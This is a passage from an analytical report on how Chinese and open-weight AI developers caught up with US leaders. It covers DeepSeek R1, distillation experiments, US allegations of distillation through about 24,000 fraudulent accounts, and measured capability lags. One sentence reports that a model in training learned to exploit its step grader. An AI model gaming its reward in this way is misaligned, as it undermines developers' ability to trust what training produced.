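A follower had to pay for an enormous training run to match GPT-4, while a developer with a good base model needed a relatively short extra phase of training to match o1. The table therefore isn't evidence that keeping more of a method secret makes followers faster.

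### Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI's outputs?

OpenAI alleged in January 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but would not give details of its evidence (Fortune, 2025). It repeated the allegation to Congress a year later, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers, responding to the paper's referees, denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They said its base model had been trained on whatever AI-written text was on the web. Guo and colleagues add that some of those web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that they did not deliberately include such text in the last phase of the base model's training.

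One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, could not be completely sure of DeepSeek's denial, but he thought other laboratories' replications made it fairly clear that its recipe works without OpenAI's examples. As its own check, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anybody could have collected o1's outputs. The trained model solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. It scored far below R1, but its improvement cannot have come from o1.

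In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that if the right answer is already among the base model's 15 or so most likely guesses, reinforcement learning can move it to the top. DeepSeek's base model guessed well, possibly in part because its training text included output from OpenAI's models. This is a fair criticism of the idea that R1 taught itself from nothing. It applies much less to o1's secret method, because OpenAI's older models did not use that method and so could not have supplied it.

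Hiding o1's raw chains of thought should also have made it harder to copy. If R1 had depended on o1's outputs, followers would probably have been slow to catch up, because they could see only summaries and final answers. They had much more room to imitate GPT-4, whose answers were fully visible.

### Known ideas, a public demonstration and stronger rivals

The main ideas behind R1 were published before o1 was released. Synthesis AI traces them to May 2022, when researchers in Tokyo and at Google found that simply asking a model to think step by step improved its answers. Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on longer thinking. They also see an earlier OpenAI paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning as a sign of where the company was heading.

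But published work could also mislead. Guo and colleagues tried rewarding individual steps and gave it up, because steps are hard to define and harder to grade, and the model learned to exploit the grader. They also tried tree search, the technique behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and found that text has far too many possible continuations. DeepSeek might have skipped both if OpenAI had published its method. Secrecy probably did slow DeepSeek down, though the paper does not record by how much.

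The timing suggests that OpenAI's demonstration of o1 prompted other developers to release similar models. None had done so in the more than two years between the step-by-step finding and o1-preview, but several did within about four months of o1-preview. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, released in November 2024, solved 50% of the AIME problems, more than o1-preview. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December. In the same week as R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot, presented a model it had trained without tree search or rewards for individual steps. Better base models in 2024 could have had a similar effect to OpenAI's announcement.

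Bostrom's expectation that a change of approach takes many months fits this case less well, since DeepSeek followed in only ten weeks. The most likely reason is that DeepSeek did not have to change its approach. It had already applied its own reinforcement-learning method to mathematics, so seeing o1 gave it a reason to put more compute into work it had begun.

Followers were also stronger than in 2020. DeepSeek started with a stockpile of 10,000 A100 chips, according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. That was ten times as many as Meta had used to train OPT-175B. In the same article, Wendy Chang, an analyst of Chinese technology, says that many of DeepSeek's techniques were not new but that combining them successfully was a remarkable feat. The team was small, with a reported 100 to 150 engineers, according to Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds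 a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*. This strength helps explain why DeepSeek could follow OpenAI, but not why so many developers did so in the same few months.

Better evidence could separate these explanations:

- **Demonstration:** DeepSeek's internal records would show when it began large training runs on checkable answers. If it began before 12 September 2024, o1 deserves less of the credit.
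- **Imitation:** Somebody could apply R1's recipe to a large base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT. If the result came close to R1, the AI-written text on the web would hardly matter.
- **Known ideas:** If OpenAI ever publishes o1's method, readers can check whether it contained anything that was not already in print.
- **Stronger followers:** Anyone has been able to use R1's recipe since January 2025. If ability is what counts, developers with weak base models should still be failing with it.

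On present evidence, known ideas and a strong base model made R1 possible, and o1 probably determined when R1 appeared. Imitation may have improved the base model, but it isn't needed to explain R1's reasoning ability, based on the public record. GPT-4 is harder to judge because its first followers published almost as little about their methods as OpenAI had.

### Hidden methods after R1

R1 weakened the case for keeping such methods secret, because anyone could now read a method that worked. Within two weeks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI scores at 139.6, almost the same as R1's 139.3. The company still kept the methods behind its best models secret.

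Followers kept catching up with capabilities even when the methods behind them were secret. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with unreleased models. Four months later DeepSeek released the weights of a model with a gold-medal score on the same problems (Willison 2025, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*), though it had the advantage of working on the problems after the competition.

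Software agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, are the main case from 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, and neither company published a training recipe with its model. On the agent tests run by Cloutier and colleagues, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

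The leaders may have kept more of their advantage in everyday use than in test scores. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 might score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable for their own work. They attributed this partly to the software Anthropic has built around its models, but mostly to the weakness of public benchmarks, where developers can raise their scores by training on similar tasks.

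## Experiments and allegations on copying a model through its outputs

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, depends on the leader selling access, because a rival cannot query a model its developer keeps private. Kokotajlo listed selling among the ways a leader's innovations spread to others, but expected leading projects to feel little pressure to sell. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell access to their models, so it matters how much a rival can learn from each answer.

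### What an answer contains

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised the term in a 2015 paper about training a small "student" model to match a large "teacher". For a language model, the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training reduces

loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v),

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words 70%, 20% and 10%. A student that sees these figures learns about all three words at once, whereas a paying customer normally sees only the word the teacher picked.

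Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for what companies now call distillation.

Besides having a stronger model write training text, developers use it to clean their training data and to grade their own model's attempts during reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Grading is most useful when a computer cannot easily check the answer, such as when a model has rewritten a large program in another language.

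### Imitating OpenAI's models in 2023

Stanford's Alpaca, the $600 model built on LLaMA-7B, was an early success. Taori and colleagues started with 175 human-written sample tasks from *Self-Instruct*, an earlier project by Wang and colleagues. They had an OpenAI model expand these into 52,000 instructions with answers, then trained LLaMA on the result. In a blind comparison, they preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

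In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues tested how much a model learns by imitating another model's outputs. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models did much worse on automatic tests. Increasing the data from 25 million to 150 million tokens barely improved the 13-billion-weight model, while starting from a larger base model helped a good deal.

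On a test of factual questions that people had typed into Google, the 13-billion-weight model answered 20% correctly before imitation and 15% after. The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and the raters often missed the difference. But when the team trained the same model on 6,000 examples made for this kind of question, its score rose to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. Imitation could therefore improve a narrow skill, but it failed to copy the whole model.

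Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its position by training a better base model. They also thought that if two companies had equally good base models, either could cheaply copy the other's style and behaviour.

### Copying reasoning in 2025

DeepSeek got far better results from distillation when it used R1 as the teacher. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, without reinforcement learning, on the 800,000 examples from the third stage of R1's training.

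| Model | Weights (billions) | AIME 2024 (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 |
| Llama student | 8 | 50.4 |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 |
| Llama student | 70 | 70.0 |
| R1, the teacher | 671 | 79.8 |

Even the smallest student model did better on this test than GPT-4o, which solved 9.3%. Guo and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen model with a long run of reinforcement learning and none of R1's examples. It reached 47.0%, well below the 72.6% of the version trained on those examples.

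*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed how few examples might be enough to copy a model's reasoning through its outputs. The team collected about 59,000 questions, chose 1,000 that were hard, varied and cleanly written, and obtained written-out reasoning for them from a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The Qwen model solved eight of the 30 AIME problems before training and 15 afterwards. When the team extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop, it solved 17, compared with 18 for the Gemini model.

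Training on all 59,000 examples raised the score only from 15 to 16, while training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave 11. With just 30 problems, a difference of one or two means little, but the rise from 8 to 15 is harder to attribute to luck.

### Why the later students learned more

The student models of 2025 started from much better base models. LLaMA-13B solved 17.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, whereas the Qwen model in *s1* could already solve some competition problems.

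*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own attempts and the teacher's probabilities guide the corrections. Every student became more accurate on a single attempt, but the gains came from problems it could already solve some of the time. After training, no student solved as many problems in a single attempt as it had in many attempts before training.

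Suppose a student model solves a problem one time in ten. The model has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 independent attempts, so the ability is there and training can make it reliable. If the model never solves a problem, training has little ability to build on, as in reinforcement learning. Imitating ChatGPT could not make LLaMA good at things it could hardly do, but a thousand examples could make Qwen use an ability it already had.

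The teachers' answers had also changed. ChatGPT mostly gave its conclusions, whereas R1 and the Gemini model wrote out their reasoning, including checks and revisions. A student that has learned to check its work can do so on thousands of problems, whereas it has to learn facts one at a time. The usefulness of written reasoning to students may also be why Google later hid Gemini's reasoning from users. Lambert thinks Google probably did so for fear of distillation.

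Part of the contrast comes from the tests. Researchers in 2023 tested whether a student model could replace ChatGPT across the board, while the 2025 tests mostly covered mathematics and similar subjects. The successful experiment with 6,000 factual examples suggests that narrow copying already worked in 2023. Somebody could separate these explanations by training the original LLaMA on R1's reasoning. If it stayed bad at mathematics, the base model would be the main reason for the difference.

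### How close a student can get

One limit is the student's size. In *Solving Without Stopping*, smaller students remained further below their teacher. On the 2026 AIME, students with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion weights scored at most a tenth of the teacher's single-attempt score when they reasoned at length. They produced too few answers, although those answers were good. On easy school problems, however, students of every size came close to the teacher if they had many attempts. Chinese companies' flagship models are hundreds of times larger than these students, so size should limit them much less.

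A better teacher model does not always produce a better student. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites several studies that found this with larger or more accurate teachers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert reports that open research projects have had great difficulty using the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. A follower therefore cannot count on improving by switching to each new leading model.

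*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that some student models outperformed their teachers. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of that to Anthropic distilling Opus into Sonnet well. But Anthropic could use its own unreleased models for this, and a rival that buys answers cannot.

A student may also be further behind than its test scores suggest. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can match its teacher's headline score but lack other abilities that made the teacher reliable. This could explain why Cloutier and colleagues prefer Anthropic's Fable to a Chinese model that might outscore it, though other explanations are possible.

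### What the American companies say happened

OpenAI's allegation against DeepSeek came first, in January 2025. That spring, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat*, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek's staff had extracted reasoning from its models and used them to grade answers and filter training data. DeepSeek has denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

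A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. Lambert assumes that each exchange produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, and the last column applies his assumption to each company.

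| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main targets | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions | 1.5–3.8 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision | 34–85 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | 130–325 |

CNAS argues that even a third of the total would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the data used to fine-tune R1, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. But a third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about eight to 21 times as much. The companies also took unequal shares. DeepSeek's comes to less than R1's fine-tuning set, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He thought the amounts taken by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, his own institute fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion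 tokens.

Anthropic has records of the requests and says it attributed them to the three companies with high confidence, using network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders cannot check the attribution. The case against MiniMax is the most detailed, because Anthropic found the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic has identified the right company, the switch is good evidence of what MiniMax wanted.

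Evidence about the effect is much weaker. Anthropic asserts that these laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but a count of exchanges cannot establish that. Anthropic also has a stake in the claim, since it competes with the three laboratories and has long supported restrictions on selling chips to China.

Some researchers have openly published their use of distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. In another, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen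 models. These papers show that the practice is ordinary, at least in research and for smaller models, but not what the companies used to train their flagship models.

### Washington's case and Beijing's answer

In a memorandum on 23 April 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, were distilling American models. He added that the copies do not have the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. Congress had apparently not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI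 Race* (2026).

In September, three US security agencies went much further than the memorandum. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. It calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but it does not follow, because a company can run a large and sophisticated operation for a modest part of its work.

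The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list includes Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025. Even so, most of the listed models cannot explain how the original R1 matched o1.

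Lambert also disputes the agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. He thinks this data is unlikely to have affected K3, because the two models came out so close together. The agencies may have evidence he has not seen. In a partly classified report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party endorsed the government's view and found that much of China's apparent progress depends on extracted capabilities.

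China's commerce ministry called the September allegations groundless. Its spokesperson said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. AsiaOne reports that at a July meeting in Chengdu, they told American officials they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

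The ministry is right that distillation is common, as Anthropic also says. The disagreement is about whether the model's owner permits it. An American company breaks no agreement when it distils its own model, or an open-weight model whose licence allows it, but opening accounts under false names to get around a ban does break one.

As of October 2026, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The list restricts exports to the organisations on it. Zhipu was already listed, but for other reasons. The companies responded more immediately by strengthening their safeguards.

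### How much of the catch-up this explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work replied that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that distillation is not the main reason. According to the essay, a frontier model's answers give a new reasoning model a very good start, but Chinese laboratories would probably not slow down much without them.

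Nobody has been able to run the experiment that would measure how much distillation helps. According to CNAS, researchers would have to train a flagship Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. They would also need the developer's base model and private data. CNAS argues instead that competent companies in a fierce market would not go to such trouble without some benefit. That is a good reason to believe distillation helps them, but it doesn't show whether they gain two weeks or six months.

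The companies' new safeguards may provide a rough test of how much distillation matters. If it were unimportant, blocking it should not delay a flagship model. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. But this is a single anonymous source, and the delay had more than one cause. New American limits on renting chips abroad will make it harder to separate the causes from now on.

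Lambert expects distillation to matter less mainly because developers are using more reinforcement learning. This method requires the model in training to generate its own attempts, which uses most of the compute, and another company's answers cannot replace them. He thinks distilled answers are most useful at the start, when a developer moves into a subject where its model has little experience, and that a great deal of work remains after that. Distilled answers are still a way around a chip shortage, because the leader's machines generate them.

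Distillation alone also leaves the follower behind. Suppose the best model on sale gains one point a month on some test. A follower takes four months to collect answers from it, train a model and release it, and ends up two points short of its teacher. The leader has gained four points by then, so the follower is six points, or six months, behind. Working faster or copying better would reduce the lag, but the follower cannot remove it without adding something of its own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* likewise treats training on rivals' outputs mainly as a way to catch up rather than overtake.

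The follower can also copy only models that are on sale. If the leader in this example uses each model privately for six months before selling it, the follower is a year behind the leader's best model. A company that stopped selling its models, as Kokotajlo imagined, would end this kind of copying but lose the revenue that now pays for much of its research.

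## Measured time lags between leaders and followers

Bostrom and Kokotajlo both expected the best AI project to be a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The lags in the case studies of GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 fall roughly within that range, but those are only three models. Several groups now measure the lag for many more models by taking a follower's test score and counting back to the first day a leader's model scored at least as well.

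In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures lags with the Progress Index, a scale on which the testing company Artificial Analysis compares models from different years. For example, on 4 November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

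On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the same subtraction gave 93 days, though neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better, and then it drops, so an average over all days is longer than the lag on a release day.

This method measures the lag only for scores that followers have already reached. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, and nobody knows how long the followers will take to match it. If the leaders speed up, the measured lag can stay short while the remaining gap grows.

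### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long comparison, because models eventually get nearly everything right and the test stops separating them. The ECI combines its benchmarks with a method from educational testing, called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmarks as exams:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the scores it has collected. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150.

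The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that, unlike an ordinary average, this method does not require every model to take the same tests or anyone to decide by hand how much each test should count.

The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year.

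### The main estimates

Epoch AI has compared Chinese models with American ones, and open-weight models with closed ones. Its *Open-weight models* also lists a lag for cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

Two governments run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates Chinese models. CAISI (2026) covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives cyber results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks from 2026 separates public tests, whose questions anyone can see, from private ones.

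| Comparison | Period or model | Lag in months | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and US | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 (range 4–14) | ECI, daily average; a difference of up to 1 point counts as level | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5, rounded to 3 | ECI, average over score levels; a statistical tie counts as level | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed | January to May 2026 | 4 | ECI, daily average; a statistical tie counts as level | Epoch AI |
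| Open and closed, cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 | A version of the ECI for cyber tests | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed, cyber | January to September 2025 | 6–10 | Own tests | AISI |
| Open and closed, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 4–7 | Own tests | AISI |
| Open and closed, private tests | 2026 | 8–10 | Dates when each side first passed set scores | 17-benchmark analysis |
| Open and closed, public tests | 2026 | 4–6 | Same | 17-benchmark analysis |
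| China and US | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | Own runs of nine benchmarks | CAISI |
| China and US | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 overall, 4 in cyber | Own runs of nine benchmarks | CAISI |
| Open and closed | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 at release, 3 a month later | Progress Index | Raschka |

Comparing China with the US is nearly the same as comparing open-weight with closed models, because almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Among open-weight models, China is ahead. In December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

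The top American companies are much closer to each other. On the ECI, Google took the record from OpenAI on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 47 days after its release. The differences in score are often smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but the leading company is clearly only weeks ahead of its nearest rival. The estimate of "a few months to a few years" better describes its lead over the Chinese companies.

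### Eight points, but only four months

Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 seems to contradict itself. Open-weight models were eight ECI points behind on average. At 14 points a year, that should take the frontier

8 / 14 = 0.57 years, or about 7 months,

but Epoch AI reports a lag of four months.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI counts as catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times, each time with a new random sample of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older leading model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can count as having caught up. When Epoch AI requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rises from four months to six.

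The last month is within the margin of error, because the average gap could be anything from 7 to 11 points, or 6 to 9 months at 14 points a year. The frontier record was also rising unusually fast, from 150.3 in October 2025 to 161.7 in April 2026, or about 21 points a year. At that rate, the leaders gain eight points in under five months.

The best open-weight model of the day had thus been clearly worse than the leaders for roughly four months, but six months is a better estimate of how far behind it was.

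The October 2025 estimate has the same oddity, pairing a lag of 3.5 months with a gap of seven points. Epoch AI counts a model as level with another even if it scores slightly lower, as it did with DeepSeek-V2 (125) and GPT-4 (126). The comparison of China with the US allows a difference of only one point, which helps explain why it gives a longer lag, seven months, over nearly the same years. That comparison also leaves out Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model that briefly matched the best closed model in 2024.

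### Small differences in score, large differences in lag

The leaders' top score rises in jumps as they release new models, so a small difference in a follower's score can change its lag by months. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 (ECI score 151.0) on 20 April 2026, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro (149.2) four days later. The first leading model to score higher than V4 Pro was GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, which puts V4 Pro 260 days behind. GPT-5 scores lower than Kimi K2.6, though. The first leading model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which puts Kimi K2.6 153 days behind.

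The two models score less than two points apart, within the margin of error, but their lags differ by three and a half months because the frontier hardly moved between August and November. CAISI's figure of eight months for V4 Pro therefore does not conflict with Epoch AI's shorter average for all open-weight models. V4 Pro is eight and a half months behind on the ECI.

The choice of tests matters even more. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and its lag depends on who is measuring:

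| Measure | What Kimi K3 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text ranking by users | Tied with GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 week |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in release date | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | The frontier of late April | 95 days |
| ECI | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | Still behind GPT-5.2 Pro | Over 7 months |

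The Arena result comes from Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), the Progress Index figure from Raschka, and the rest from scaling01. The 95 days end with the release of the weights in late July.

On Arena, people choose which of two answers they prefer, which favours models that are pleasant to use. The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, according to scaling01, who considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability.

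K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list, but the list had no tests of cyber skills or long documents and little serious mathematics. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's cyber skills were significantly below those of the newest frontier models.

Kimi K3 was at the frontier in some areas. It ranked first at building web pages, ahead of Fable 5, and matched it at writing efficient code for AI chips. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute went much further in a report entitled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, he wrote that K3 had overturned the view that Chinese models trail by six to eight months. That conclusion is reasonable if the Arena and Artificial Analysis rankings are the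 right measure, but it is hard to defend on the ECI or in mathematics.

### Training towards the test

Public tests make the lag look shorter than it is if followers train towards those tests more than leaders do, or more often leave the test questions in their training data by accident.

The analysis of 17 benchmarks supports this. For each benchmark, it takes a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each score. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

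CAISI found a similar contrast in a single model. By DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. In CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show where the difference lies:

| Test | V4 Pro (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME, public) | 97 | 92 |
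| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 74 | 79 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 44 | 60 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46 | 63 |

GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern two months later. Zhipu placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. CAISI agreed that the model was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

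The gap on private tests could also look larger than it is for two other reasons. People who run these tests often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer, so they use copies of its models hosted by other companies, and a badly configured copy performs worse. Leading developers have also had access to parts of some private tests. OpenAI, for example, had access to some FrontierMath problems.

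CAISI largely avoided the first problem. It ran the weights on its own servers, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up, and fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results. It is still an American agency with orders to assess what its parent, NIST, calls adversary AI systems, so it helps that the ECI also puts V4 Pro more than eight months behind. At least in this case, much of the discrepancy was between tests chosen by DeepSeek and tests chosen by others, whether public or private.

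The lag also seems larger on long tasks than on short ones. On AISI's short cyber exercises, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself. On one such attack, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and adds that it did not tune its set-up for open-weight models.

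### Models that stay inside the laboratory

All these lags run from one release date to another. As with GPT-3 and GPT-4, completion dates can give a different answer. The lag between finished models is

lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. If Anthropic held Fable 5.1 for just as long, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as it was ready, the 64-day lag between their releases would mean a 178-day lag between the dates the models were ready.

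GPT-4's 218-day delay hid even more of the leader's advantage in 2023. American companies may also spend longer on safety testing than Chinese ones, which scaling01 guesses could add another month to the real gap.

Mythos Preview gives an idea of how far ahead an unreleased model can be. Anthropic's staff could use a version of it from 24 February 2026, and in April the company offered it only to selected partners. scaling01 converts Anthropic's figures into an ECI score of about 161 (range 158 to 166). The best public model in late February scored 156.2, and none reached 161 until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. If the February version was as good as the later one, which scaling01 could not confirm, Anthropic was privately about two months ahead of everything the public could use. Its advantage was greater in cyber skills, where Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos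 Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

A hidden model of this kind barely changes the backward-looking lag. The public frontier passed Kimi K3's ECI score on 5 March, so counting Mythos Preview from 24 February would put K3 only nine days further behind. The hidden model matters much more for how far followers still have to go. scaling01 extended the trend lines and forecast that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. They may get there sooner, because the forecast used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 and Epoch AI later gave it 157.3.

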